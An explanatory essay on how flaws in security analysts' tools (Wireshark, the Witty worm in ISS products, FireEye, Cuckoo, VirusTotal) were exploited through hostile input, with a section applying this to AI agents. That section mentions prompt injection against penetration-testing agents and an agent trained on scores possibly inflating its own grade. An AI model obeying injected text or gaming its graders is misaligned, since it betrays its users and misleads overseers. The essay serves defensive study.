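# Historical vulnerabilities in security analysts' own tools and what they predict for AI agents

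## Analysts' tools and the hostile data they read

Security analysts work out what a piece of malicious software does, what passed over a network during a break-in, or what a seized phone contains. The term "analyst tool" here means any software that a security worker uses to examine, test or record something that may be hostile. These tools have to read whatever the adversary left behind, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in them that an attacker could trigger through the material being examined.

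In *Ucieczka z Matrixa*, a talk at a Polish security conference, Mateusz Jurczyk (2014) described finding a Flash file on a popular Chinese website in 2012. He wanted to see how it worked, so he loaded it into Sothink SWF Decompiler, a program that turns compiled Flash files back into readable code. A few seconds later, he attached a debugger, a tool for looking inside a running program, because the decompiler itself now needed investigating.

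The rest of the talk dealt with attacks on analysts' tools in general. Malware authors can guess which programs an analyst will use. If one of those programs has a flaw, they can build a file that exploits it to run their code on the analyst's machine when the analyst opens the file. In 2014 Jurczyk, who worked at Google's Project Zero (a team that looks for flaws in widely used software), knew of no malware that did this, but he thought someone could probably write a reliable attack on IDA Pro, the leading disassembler.

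Attackers have wanted access to analysts. In an article for the security company SentinelOne, Jared Stroud recounts a 2021 report by the antivirus firm ESET that hackers linked to North Korea had planted malicious libraries in pirated copies of IDA Pro. Stroud suspects they chose IDA Pro because a computer that has it probably holds security research too. The campaign needed only a victim willing to install a pirated copy, not a flaw in IDA Pro, so it is evidence of the attackers' motive but only weak evidence of how well the software resists attack.

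### Five kinds of tool

Packet analysers, of which Wireshark is the best known, record and decode network traffic. On Linux, recording requires root (unrestricted administrator) rights. Intrusion detectors do similar decoding continuously and raise an alarm when traffic looks like an attack.

Malware scanners read every file that reaches a computer, and Jurczyk noted that they do so with the rights of an administrator or of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Malware sandboxes run suspicious programs in isolation to record their behaviour.

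Disassemblers translate a program's machine code into a form people can read, and decompilers try to recover something close to the original source. They usually run under the analyst's own account, so they can open anything that account can.

Exploit frameworks are collections of ready-made attacks that testers use, with permission, against a client's systems. They send hostile data and must also read the replies, and they often store passwords and files from earlier targets. Forensic software copies and searches seized phones and disks. It often runs with administrator rights because it reads disks below the level of ordinary files, and its output may be used in court.

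All of these tools read hostile input, which is data whose content an adversary chose. A malware sample is the obvious example, but a server's reply to a tester's scan is also hostile input if the server's owner expected the scan.

### How a parser fails

A parser is code that reads a file or message and turns it into structured data, such as a list of names or a table of program sections. A dissector is the parser for a single network protocol inside a packet analyser.

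Suppose a file format stores each name as a length followed by the letters, and one record in a hostile file gives the length as 32 but supplies 400 bytes. A carelessly written program reserves 32 bytes of memory, then copies until the record ends. The extra 368 bytes overwrite whatever the program stored next to the name, which might include the address of the instructions it will run next. Random bytes there usually crash the program, but an attacker who chooses them carefully can make it run instructions of the attacker's choosing, which is called code execution. A single comparison before the copy, to check that the data fits in the reserved memory, prevents the overflow.

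This check is easy to write, but programmers can easily forget it because a real format has many such fields. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, has a guideline for its programmers called *The Rule Of 2*. In it, the browser's security team explains that risk grows wherever code branches on the byte values it reads, because each branch gives an attacker some influence over what the program does next. The team considers formats simple enough to parse with confidence very rare.

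Analysts do not always know that a parser is running. In October 2014 the researcher Michal Zalewski warned on a mailing list that many of them routinely ran the small Linux program strings on files from the internet, believing that it only searched for readable text. The program also passed the files to a library that parses several dozen executable formats, with very little checking. In a reply on the list, *Re*, Frysinger (2014) called using that library for anything security-sensitive "a terrible terrible idea" and expected its range errors to continue.

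### Four classes of flaw

The 32-byte name is an example of memory corruption, in which hostile input makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't. It affects programs written in languages such as C and C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer. Python, Java and Rust (except in code marked unsafe) do these checks themselves. The Chromium guideline cites an estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year are of this kind. That estimate is for general-purpose software, and the other 30% or so are vulnerabilities of other kinds.

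WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger, had both a memory flaw and a flaw that let data act as a command, on the same channel. Analysts sometimes run malware in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and use WinDbg to watch its operating system from outside. In work published in 2010, Jurczyk automatically altered the messages between the two to see what would break. The code that handled the message protocol held up. But WinDbg also copied program files out of the virtual machine's memory and passed them to a helper library that validated almost nothing, and there he found memory corruption. At the same time, Alex Ionescu discovered that the protocol let the watched machine send WinDbg any debugger command, including one that starts programs on the analyst's real computer. The debugger was carrying out a legitimate command from the wrong party. Jurczyk rated this attack 100%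 stable, which attacks on memory often are not. Rewriting WinDbg in a safer language would have fixed the memory corruption but not the flaw Ionescu found. Jurczyk's remedy for that flaw was a secure mode that disables the debugger's power to interfere with the computer it runs on.

Unsafe loading of stored objects can occur when a program rebuilds its working state from a file. Some formats store only values, but others, such as Python's pickle, can also name functions for the program to call during the rebuilding, so whoever wrote the file decides what runs. Stroud describes a similar attack, reported by Google's threat analysts, in which attackers used puppet accounts to ask known security researchers for help with an unfinished exploit. The supposed exploit was a project for Microsoft's Visual Studio programming environment that ran the attackers' command.

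Tools write files outside the intended folder mostly when extracting archives and other containers that store a name for each item. A name can contain steps up to a parent folder. If the tool joins that name to its output folder without checking, the item lands elsewhere on the disk, perhaps overwriting a program that the computer will later run. The Chromium guideline gives such a path as an example of a value that a parser can read safely but that remains untrustworthy afterwards.

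### Three kinds of harm

The mildest result is a crash. This may only waste an afternoon if the tool is a disassembler, but a crashed intrusion detector can leave the network unmonitored until someone restarts the tool, and that may be all the attacker wanted.

It is worse if an attacker takes over the machine running the tool, and how much worse depends on the tool's privileges. An analyst's computer may hold other clients' samples, details of unpublished vulnerabilities and passwords to other systems.

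The remaining harm is that the tool keeps running but reports false findings. An attacker can cause this by taking over the machine, but a record that two parsers read differently may be enough to hide a file from a search. This harm is the hardest to notice because a false result looks like any other.

Public vulnerability records probably undercount falsified findings. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a falsified finding damages integrity. But the same rules exclude the mere ability to evade "inherently imperfect detection", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The records therefore include scanner crashes caused by malware but generally omit a scanner's failure to recognise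 malware.

### Recording, reporting and containing flaws

A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, used so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many software makers assign identifiers for their own products. For other products, MITRE, the programme's secretariat, can assign one on request. MITRE acknowledges that there have been important vulnerabilities for which nobody outside the programme ever requested an identifier. A small forensic utility may therefore have no CVEs because it is sound or because nobody has looked for flaws in it.

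Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after an agreed time. Jurczyk reported a batch of flaws in IDA Pro to its maker, Hex-Rays, on 6 September 2014, and the company released fixes on 15 September. In October he published the original reports and thanked the company for its speed (Jurczyk, 2014, *SECURE 2014 slide deck and Hex-Rays IDA Pro advisories published*). A zero-day is a flaw that someone uses or publishes before the vendor knows of it or before a fix exists.

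Project Zero has usually given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team will drop the extra 30 days and publish 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich argues that language models help attackers find the same bugs and let them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra month protects nobody. The schedule is gradual because vendors objected that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the AI company Anthropic will move faster, allowing 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest on reports from January 2027. Silvanovich rejects setting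 deadlines by severity, arguing that a bug's severity has no bearing on whether an attacker will find it.

Disclosure repairs flaws one at a time, while privilege separation limits the damage from those that remain by splitting a program so that the part reading hostile input has few rights. Wireshark illustrates both the method and its limits. Gerald Combs (2010) observed on the project's blog that people commonly ran Wireshark as root on Linux, though hardly anyone would run Firefox that way. They did it because capturing packets requires root. But capturing is a small job, and most of Wireshark's security bugs had been in the dissection code, according to *Privilege Separation*, a page of Wireshark developers' notes. The developers therefore moved everything that needed special rights into a tiny separate program, dumpcap. In their notes for people who package Wireshark, they warn in capitals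 against running its more than two million lines of code as root.

One developer, Guy Harris, had considered a simpler design in which a single program would give up its root rights and briefly reclaim them to open the network device. But he realized that an attacker who gained code execution through a dissector could reclaim them the same way, so the privileged code has to run in a separate process from the dissectors. Even with this separation, dumpcap protects the operating system more than the analyst, because the dissectors still run with all the analyst's access. The developers thought that moving dissection into its own restricted process as well "would be really useful".

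Chromium's programmers follow a stricter rule, which lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. They count an ordinary user's account as high privilege because it can reach everything that person values. A C program that dissects hostile packets under the analyst's login therefore breaks the rule, with or without dumpcap. Analysts' tools exist to read untrustworthy input, so they can comply only by giving up the unsafe language or the high privilege.

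Chromium usually gives up privilege by running untrusted code in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Malware analysts typically use a virtual machine for this. Jurczyk pointed out that a virtual machine is less isolated than people assume, because it shares folders, a clipboard, graphics commands and simulated devices with its host, and researchers had already published escapes through several of these. Jurczyk advised switching off whatever the job does not need, and thought an attack on an analyst's copy of IDA Pro was likely enough, but that one that also broke out of a sandbox inside a stripped-down virtual machine was possible but improbable.

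### AI agents and evaluation harnesses

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. Security firms now use agents for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that testers carry out with exploit frameworks. Whoever controls the target system can write the web pages, error messages and files that the agent reads. Besides the older flaws in its tools, the agent faces prompt injection, in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction.

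An evaluation harness is the software that gives an agent a task, runs it in an environment and scores the result. Its grader decides whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may report in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader may examine either, and the agent helped produce both, so the grader is in a similar position to a forensic tool examining a disk that the suspect has been using.

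The comparison needs some care because an agent under test may not be anyone's adversary. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The grader marked this unforeseen solution as a failure, so the score was misleading even though no one had attacked the grader. An agent rewarded in training for high scores could cause the opposite error and receive a higher score than it deserves.

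In *Chromium Docs*, a short post on the browser guideline, Simon Willison (2025) noted that it resembles what he calls the "lethal trifecta" for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Both rules tolerate hostile input unless it is combined with too much power. Programmers can satisfy the browser guideline by switching to a memory-safe language, but no such language exists for the text that a model reads.

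Whether past vulnerabilities in analysts' tools predict those in AI agents depends on what caused the past ones. If the cause was mostly memory errors in C, such as copying 400 bytes into a 32-byte buffer, agents and their harnesses should avoid most of them because people tend to write them in Python. If the cause was that programs with broad privileges acted on data chosen by an adversary, changing languages prevents only memory corruption, and agents should fail much as WinDbg did when it ran commands sent by the machine it was debugging.

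## Packet analysers and intrusion detectors: the Witty worm and Wireshark

In March 2004 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, infected about 12,000 machines running security software from Internet Security Systems (ISS). Analysts named it Witty, after a phrase in its code. ISS sold a personal firewall called BlackICE and a family of network sensors called RealSecure. Both used a component called the Protocol Analysis Module, which decoded traffic to recognise attacks. The worm got in through the module's decoder for ICQ, a popular chat service.

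### How a monitor catches a worm

The decoder copied the nickname, first name, last name and email address from an ICQ message, each into a 512-byte space, without checking that it fitted, so a longer value would overflow the space. Maiffret (2004), of eEye Digital Security, the firm that found the flaw, described this in *Internet Security Systems PAM ICQ Server Response Processing Vulnerability*. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, wrote that the products had none of the protections then available to make such an overflow harder to exploit. The CERT Coordination Center, in *Internet Security Systems Protocol Analysis Module (PAM) does not properly handle ICQ* (2004), reported that BlackICE and RealSecure ran on Windows with SYSTEM privileges, which give a program control of nearly everything on the computer.

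The attack worked even if the victim opened nothing and did not use ICQ. Packets carry port numbers that indicate which service they belong to, and the module treated any packet with the right number as an ICQ message. Internet Security Systems acknowledged in *Vulnerability in ICQ Parsing in ISS Products* (2004) that the message did not need to belong to a real ICQ session. eEye's researchers took over a copy of BlackICE in its "paranoid" configuration, presumably because even a very strict firewall of this kind has to read a packet before it can accept or reject it.

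The packet did not need to be addressed to the victim. A network card normally discards traffic meant for other machines, but an intrusion detector puts the card in promiscuous mode, which turns this filtering off, and reads everything that passes. Even a detector that offers no services and never replies to anyone copies strangers' data into its memory.

*Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) shows that a mistake in how Witty generated random addresses kept it from ever sending a packet to about 10% of the internet. Yet 404 of the 12,451 infected addresses observed in the first 75 minutes were in that tenth. Some were probably machines whose addresses had changed or that shared an address with others. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver thought that some of those infected early on were passive monitors, which caught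 the worm from packets addressed to other machines.

### Twenty-nine hours

eEye told ISS about the flaw on 8 March, and according to Weaver and Ellis, ISS released patched versions the next day. Both companies went public on 18 March. Maiffret's announcement went out just before 4 p.m. Pacific time, and the worm appeared at 8:45 p.m. the following evening, less than 29 hours later. Weaver and Ellis thought a skilled author could have written and tested it in that time, but also considered that the attacker might have known of the flaw in advance.

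The disclosure was coordinated, but sources conflict on whether fixes for every product were ready before the announcement. ISS's alert of 18 March listed updates for the home and server editions of BlackICE as coming "soon", while Computerworld reported that a fix had been available since 9 March. Both statements could be true of different products, in which case some BlackICE users learned of the flaw before they could fix it.

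### What the telescope measured

CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that measures the internet, recorded the outbreak with a network telescope, a block of addresses with almost no computers behind it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so whatever arrives is an accident or an attack. The block held about 1/256 of the internet's addresses at the time, and Witty picked its targets at random, so the telescope received roughly one in every 256 packets that each infected machine sent. The researchers could use those packets to count the infected machines and estimate how fast each was transmitting.

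Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, counted 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty. The outbreak peaked after about 45 minutes, when the worm had reached most of the vulnerable machines, which they estimated at 12,000 at most. Shannon said that it "nailed just about all of them" (San Diego Supercomputer Center, *CAIDA Researchers Track the Wicked Witty Worm*, 2004), a slight exaggeration, since the worm could not reach a tenth of the vulnerable machines.

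Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm, overwrote 65 kilobytes of disk at a random position, and repeated the cycle until someone restarted it or it crashed, often permanently. Within twelve hours, half of the infected machines had stopped sending copies, which Shannon and Moore attributed mainly to the damage. They called Witty the first widespread worm to carry a destructive payload and the first to attack a security product.

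The telescope did not record every packet sent to it. Kumar and colleagues reconstructed the worm's random numbers to work out how many packets each machine had sent, then compared that with how many arrived. After about 800 seconds the telescope's connection was full, and it was losing nearly 30% of the traffic from even the best-connected machines. Kumar and colleagues estimated total traffic at about four million packets a second, while Shannon and Moore had given a peak of more than eleven million. The count for the first ten seconds should be sound, because the telescope was losing little or nothing that early.

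Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy of the worm had essentially no chance of finding 110 vulnerable machines in ten seconds, so they concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets or with machines already under control. Kumar and colleagues traced 110 early victims to a single US military site. These machines behaved like ordinary victims rather than remote-controlled ones, which suggested that the attacker had used a list. The researchers speculated that the attacker was an ISS insider.

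The firm Errata Security (2014) argued that there had been no list. The site, Fort Huachuca in Arizona, ran intrusion detectors for the rest of the Army. Sensors at other bases used the fort's addresses for management while they watched much larger ranges. A random packet is 65,536 times as likely to reach a sensor that watches 65,536 addresses as a computer with one address, so Shannon and Moore's calculation does not apply to such a sensor. Using CAIDA's data, the firm estimated that Witty would reach 90% of these sensors within 1.2 seconds, but would need about six minutes for sensors watching only 32 addresses.

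Kumar and colleagues had considered passive monitoring and rejected it, because many of the military machines began transmitting before any worm packet had reached the block of addresses around them. That objection does not hold if the sensors were monitoring other blocks. Errata Security also had evidence from the worm's packets, which Witty padded with adjacent memory contents. Later copies inherited some of this padding, so it can show which copies descended from which. A hundred seeded machines should have produced about a hundred different paddings, but the firm found two.

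This explanation seems better to me, although the firm did not know how many sensors the Army had or exactly what each one monitored. If it is right, Witty's first victims were infected early because they monitored so much traffic.

Dan Ingevaldson, a research director at ISS, told Computerworld that customers knew they had to apply the latest updates and that those who had done so were safe. CRN's *Witty Worm Sneaks Through ISS Firewalls* reports that the company estimated only about 2% of its customers could be open to attack. Ken Dunham, an outside analyst, advised ISS customers to disable the firewall until they had patched it. Shannon and Moore, however, concluded that the victims had done about as much as anyone could ask by buying and installing protection, and that a day was too short a time to expect them to patch it. They also noted that Witty's pool of victims was far smaller than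 that of earlier worms, so being uncommon no longer protected a program. This matters for analysts' tools because most of them are uncommon programs.

### From Ethereal to Wireshark

Other traffic-monitoring tools had similar flaws. Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, prepares traffic for inspection in modules called preprocessors. In spring 2003, researchers disclosed memory overflows in two of them, one of which ISS's own researchers had found. In 2015, Google researchers found that attackers could take over the FireEye appliance, another passive monitor, through the traffic it monitored. One release of tcpdump, a command-line packet analyser, fixed about 90 CVEs in September 2017. Nearly all involved reading past the end of a packet, which can crash a program or expose memory but rarely gives an attacker control.

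Wireshark, which was called Ethereal until 2006, has the longest public record of the group. Before the name change, the developers of OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system known for strict security, had dropped Ethereal from their collection of add-on software because of its repeated vulnerabilities.

Volunteers have written hundreds of dissectors for Wireshark, mostly in C. Contributors usually understand the protocol and have some sample traffic, which is enough to show that the dissector decodes well-formed packets. It reveals little about how the code handles malformed packets, and in C each unchecked length may become a memory error. The code also keeps changing. In April 2026, a single maintenance release updated Wireshark's support for more than 100 protocols.

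The attacker chooses which of these dissectors to target, so a protocol the analyst has never heard of is as useful to the attacker as a common one. The April release fixed dissectors for a cryptocurrency and for a protocol that controls document scanners. Heavily used dissectors also keep failing, and the one for Wi-Fi traffic appears in at least eleven advisories between 2016 and July 2026.

### Eight advisories, then 149

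Wireshark's *Security Advisories* page lists 62 notices for 2016 and 57 for 2018. The number then dropped and stayed lower, with 29 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and eight in 2025. At the end of 2025, a reader of the list might reasonably have thought that the code had few vulnerabilities left.

The project had issued seven more by the end of February 2026, the last three in its release of 25 February. The April release added 43, and the next release added one. Wireshark fixed 12 in July and 28 in August. The Linux news site Linuxiac counted 19 in September (*Wireshark 4.6.9 Packet Analyzer Fixes 19 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 39 on 19 November (*Wireshark 4.6.10 Packet Analyzer Fixes 39 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The total for 2026 so far is 149, more than in the previous seven years combined.

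The developers attributed the April surge to "a recent trend in AI-assisted vulnerability reports". In November Wireshark also credited an internal review. The code is unlikely to have become nearly twenty times worse in a year, and at least some of the flaws were old. Wireshark's *Pcapng file parser crash* (2026), an August advisory credited to the research team at the company Aisle, covers every version back to 4.4.0, and the project was already patching the 4.4 branch in 2024. Other flaws were newer. One in the dissector for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, affected only the 4.6 series, which began in 2025.

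So the low figure for 2025 mostly reflected how hard people were looking for bugs, and the same may be true of other analyst tools with few CVEs. The totals are imperfect because some advisories combine several bugs, and the April notes list several memory overflows as ordinary bugs with no advisory.

### Crashes and code execution

Most of these flaws are much less serious than the one Witty used. Of the 43 advisories in April, 27 describe only a crash, eleven describe an infinite or very long loop, one describes a memory leak, and four describe a crash with "possible code execution". Those four flaws were in the TLS dissector, the dissector for Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol, an audio decoder and the feature that imports a user's settings. The French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR (2026), listed remote code execution among the risks of the batch.

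A memory-safe language would prevent most of the code execution. Many of the crashes would still happen, because a safe program typically stops when it catches an illegal read. The endless loops, which make up a quarter of the batch, would also remain.

Wireshark's *TLS dissector crash and possible code execution* (2026) says that an attacker could trigger the flaw by putting a malformed packet on the network or by persuading someone to open a malformed capture file. "Possible" is the developers' judgement about a memory error, made before anyone has shown an attack. The project knows of no exploits, but this is only limited reassurance, because on 18 March 2004 ISS had also said only that it believed exploitation was possible.

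There are better reasons to think that a worm like Witty will not spread through Wireshark. Compilers and operating systems now routinely include the protections that ISS's products lacked, so an overflow that would once have given an attacker control of the machine often just crashes the program. Witty also needed thousands of machines to be running the vulnerable software at the same time. BlackICE ran all day on machines connected to the internet, while most people start Wireshark when they have a problem to investigate. A targeted attack is easier to imagine, since an investigator who receives a capture file from a compromised network is likely to open it.

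### What the maintainers did

Wireshark's developers moved packet capture into a separate program, dumpcap, so an attacker who takes over a dissector gains the analyst's access but not control of the whole computer. A similar split would probably have protected the disks of Witty's victims, because writing directly to a disk on Windows requires administrator rights. It would not have stopped the worm from spreading, since ordinary programs can send packets.

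The split also depends on dumpcap being secure. Dumpcap is small, so reviewers have less to check, but it still contains a parser. The ordinary bug fixes in April include one for memory corruption in dumpcap's header-parsing code, which an attacker could reach from another machine.

Warnings against running Wireshark as root came with the split. They take little effort to add, but they protect only users who follow them. Anyone who still runs Wireshark as root loses the benefit of dumpcap, because the dissectors then run with full rights again.

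The third measure is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of deliberately damaged data and watching for failures. Wireshark's developers run fuzzing jobs routinely, and the April notes attribute three fixes to these jobs, all from captures generated in March and April. The same release needed 43 security fixes, so years of fuzzing had missed many bugs. Randomly damaged data usually fails a parser's first check and rarely contains the combination of valid fields needed to reach a bug deeper in the code. An AI system or a person can read the code and work backwards from an unchecked copy to the packet that would reach it.

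Fuzzing also detects only failures that a machine can recognise, such as a crash or a hang. The April notes include a dissector for audio and video networks that labelled a count of received frames as packets transmitted. No fuzzer would have flagged this error, because the program ran without crashing or hanging.

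## Malware scanners and sandboxes: the FireEye appliance

The FireEye appliance monitored traffic passively, as the ISS sensors did, but it also copied the attachments employees received and the files they downloaded, then opened and ran the copies to analyse them. FireEye, an American security company, sold it to businesses and governments. Customers plugged it into a mirror port, a socket on a network switch that delivers a copy of passing traffic, usually where the internal network met the internet.

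Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero described three kinds of analysis that the appliance performed. It compared the traffic with lists of known malicious addresses and patterns. It also examined each file without running it (static analysis). The Malware Input Processor did this by starting a helper program for the type of file. One helper unpacked Mac disk images, another disassembled Flash files, and a third checked PNG images for malformed data. Finally, the appliance ran the file in a virtual machine that recorded its behaviour, and compared the recording with the behaviour of known malware.

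The virtual machine isolated a malicious file from the rest of the appliance while the file ran. But the helper programs read the same file outside the virtual machine, directly on the appliance.

### A decompiler that ran its input

In December 2015 Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich disclosed a flaw in the helper for Java programs. The helper passed each program to JODE, an open-source decompiler, and searched the resulting source code for suspicious patterns. Malware authors often scramble the text in their programs, such as web addresses, and include a routine that restores it when the program runs. JODE looked for such routines and executed them to make the text readable. It ran them in a small simulated Java machine, but code there could still call the real Java functions that start other programs. An attacker could therefore disguise hostile code as an unscrambling routine, and the appliance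 would run it during static analysis.

The attacker only had to send an email with a malicious attachment. The appliance analysed the file as it passed, so the recipient did not need to read the message. The hostile code then ran with the rights of the Malware Input Processor, which could already read sensitive traffic, and a second flaw gave the code full control of the appliance. Ormandy blacked out the description of the second flaw because FireEye wanted more time to fix it.

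An attacker who controlled the appliance could read employees' email, passwords and downloads, and in some configurations could alter traffic passing through it. The appliance usually had a second connection to the internet for updates, so Ormandy thought a worm could spread from one customer's device to another's. Four product lines were vulnerable in their default configuration.

JODE was working as its programmers intended, and no memory was corrupted. Running it inside a disposable virtual machine would have contained the damage, but switching to a memory-safe language would have made no difference because JODE was already written in Java. JODE may have been a reasonable tool for a programmer trying to recover lost source code, but FireEye installed it where any stranger could send it a file.

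### Two disclosures in one year

Three months earlier, in a London talk titled *Playing with Fire*, Felix Wilhelm of the German security firm ERNW had shown flaws both inside and outside the virtual machine (Wilhelm, 2015). Malware in the virtual machine often tries to contact a server, so the appliance simulated several kinds of server outside the virtual machine to keep the malware communicating. The imitation chat server copied text from the malware into fixed-size areas of memory without checking the length, and Wilhelm used one such overflow to take over the program that ran the virtual machine.

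Wilhelm found the other route in static analysis. The Malware Input Processor unpacked archives with p7zip, an open-source program. A publicly reported bug let p7zip extract a link to another folder, then follow that link when it wrote the next file. An attacker could craft an archive that replaced one of the appliance's own analysis scripts, and the appliance would later run the replacement. Wilhelm rated this attack 100% reliable, which he did not say of the overflow. A further flaw in a management program gave him full control.

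Wilhelm recommended running static analysis in a virtual machine too, and writing parsers in memory-safe languages. The virtual machine would also have contained the JODE flaw, though three months was a short time to redesign the product.

FireEye and ERNW disagree about how the disclosure went. In ERNW's *Sending Mixed Signals*, founder Enno Rey wrote that FireEye had patches for the main flaws by the end of June, which he considered "impressively fast". ERNW sent FireEye a draft of its report at about the same time. FireEye objected that the draft revealed too much about how the product worked, while ERNW thought readers needed some of this detail to understand the flaws. According to Rey, ERNW removed material several times and postponed publication whenever FireEye asked, so that more customers could update.

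The two companies met in Las Vegas on 5 August. Rey believed they had reached a preliminary agreement, and they shook hands on parting. Less than a day later, ERNW received a cease-and-desist letter stating that they had reached no consensus. ERNW sent a draft without the disputed material on 11 August, and two days later a Hamburg court granted FireEye an injunction.

In a statement quoted in SC Media's *FireEye obtains injunction over security firm's vulnerability disclosure*, FireEye said it did not object to ERNW disclosing the vulnerabilities, but that the report exposed trade secrets and put customers at risk. FireEye said it had repeatedly asked ERNW to reconsider, and "ERNW refused". Both companies eventually approved a report on the flaws. Rey said the injunction mostly concerned the product's architecture and did not cover the core vulnerabilities.

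Neither company has published the correspondence that might show what they agreed to in Las Vegas. FireEye had good reason to worry about its customers, since some had not installed the patches and a description of the architecture could help attackers find new flaws. But anyone with an appliance could study the architecture directly, as Project Zero soon did.

FireEye treated Project Zero very differently. It supplied test equipment and technical support, sent customers temporary protection within hours of the report, and fixed the JODE flaw within two days. Ormandy named the appliance's main components and several of its helper programs in his account, whereas Wilhelm's slides have an empty pair of brackets in the passage on supported file types. FireEye may have changed its approach after the bad publicity in September, or it may have been less willing to take Google to court.

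Other researchers also had mixed experiences with FireEye. *How to get root access on FireEye OS* (pz, 2014) describes a way out of the appliance's restricted administrator shell. FireEye answered at once, gave regular updates and released a fix that July. Kristian Hermansen, however, published an unfixed flaw in September 2015 and complained that he had tried for 18 months to work with the company without success. *Researcher disclosed 0day flaw in FireEye and offers others for sale* (Paganini, 2015) reports that Hermansen also said FireEye had no process for outside reports, and that he was asking about $10,000 each for further flaws. He was therefore not a neutral witness, but ERNW also needed nearly three weeks and a message on Twitter to get its first reply.

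### What comes back from the virtual machine

Cuckoo Sandbox was a free alternative, popular with independent researchers and small organisations. Its host computer sent a sample into a virtual machine, then collected activity logs, screenshots and any files the malware had created. In October 2014, researchers at the German antivirus company G DATA discovered that malware could choose where on the host those files went. Their *Cuckoo Sandbox Evasion PoC available* (2014) describes the flaw.

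Cuckoo's developers had made the host reject file names containing steps up to a parent folder, but it still accepted absolute paths, which start at the top of the disk. Python's function for joining paths discards the intended output folder when it receives an absolute path. Python's documentation describes this behaviour, but the developers said they had not expected it. Malware might run its own commands on the host by overwriting the right file.

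Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the flaw affected every version since 0.6. The developers released a fixed version within hours of G DATA's report and planned to reconsider the upload mechanism's design.

The malware in this attack used the channel that Cuckoo needed to return its results, so it did not have to break out of the virtual machine. The code that received those results handled hostile input, as a file parser does and as FireEye's simulated chat server did. G DATA noted that the harm depended on the host. An attacker would gain little by compromising a separate machine that ran Cuckoo under a restricted account on an isolated network, but small companies and independent researchers were less likely to have such a setup.

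In 2018 the Berlin security firm Cure53 tested Cuckoo in an audit that covered virtual machine escapes, falsified results and maliciously compressed files (Cure53, 2018). Hatching's *Cuckoo Sandbox 2.0.6 pentest* reported no critical problems in the analysis, but some security problems in the surrounding architecture. Its advice on updating mentioned sflock, the component that unpacks archives.

Cuckoo's code is still used in CAPEv2, which began in 2019 as a modified copy of Cuckoo, according to *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022). In 2025 researchers found that a malware sample could prevent CAPEv2 from reporting on it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-61301* attributes this to behaviour data so large or so deeply nested that the software that saves the reports cannot handle it. The malware stays inside the virtual machine, but the analyst gets an incomplete report or none.

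*Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) describes a similar failure in Triage, a commercial sandbox. Triage produced a truncated report and scored the test sample 1 out of 10, the lowest score on its scale. The misleading score was visible to any user, but the researchers could not inspect Triage's code, so their explanation of the cause is a guess.

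An analyst might not suspect that a sample has sabotaged its own report, because reports with little detail are common. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026), a November study that used CAPEv2, obtained detailed behaviour graphs from only 73 of 263 samples of the DCRat malware family and from none of the 200 samples of the Phorpiex family. Malware can reveal little for ordinary reasons, such as its control server having gone offline.

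### The dispute over VirusTotal

VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, passes each uploaded file to more than 70 antivirus products and shares samples with the products' makers. In April 2022 the Israeli firm Cysource said it had run commands inside the VirusTotal platform. According to The Hacker News' *RCE Vulnerability in VirusTotal* (2022), Cysource's researchers had uploaded an image in DjVu, an old format for scanned documents. The file exploited a flaw in ExifTool, a widely used program that reads image details such as date and camera model. ExifTool's maintainers had released a fix on 13 April 2021, and Cysource reported its finding to Google on 30 April, so the machines it reached were probably only weeks behind on updates.

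Cysource claimed to have gained high-privilege access to more than 50 internal computers at Google and its partners, according to iTnews Asia's *Google's VirusTotal service vulnerable for over eight months*. Bernardo Quintero, VirusTotal's founder, replied that none of the machines belonged to VirusTotal and that it did not use the vulnerable version of ExifTool. He told The Hacker News that the code had run on other companies' scanning systems, and the outlet revised its story. Quintero also said he had explained this to the researchers in May 2021.

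When The Daily Swig asked for a response, Cysource said that its findings had been checked and that Google and VirusTotal had collaborated on the publication, but it did not identify any machine as VirusTotal's. It had also observed that each new upload reached more computers. Quintero's account explains this well, since VirusTotal distributes samples to other companies. His account would also help explain why The Hacker News described an immediate fix while iTnews Asia dated it to January 2022. If several companies owned the vulnerable machines, there may have been no single repair date.

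Even by Quintero's account, code from a sample ran on machines belonging to security companies. This may have been harmless on some of them, because a malware sandbox is supposed to run hostile code. But Cysource reported finding databases and other internal services nearby, which suggests that at least some machines were poorly isolated. A company can run samples in a sealed virtual machine but read their metadata on an ordinary server beforehand.

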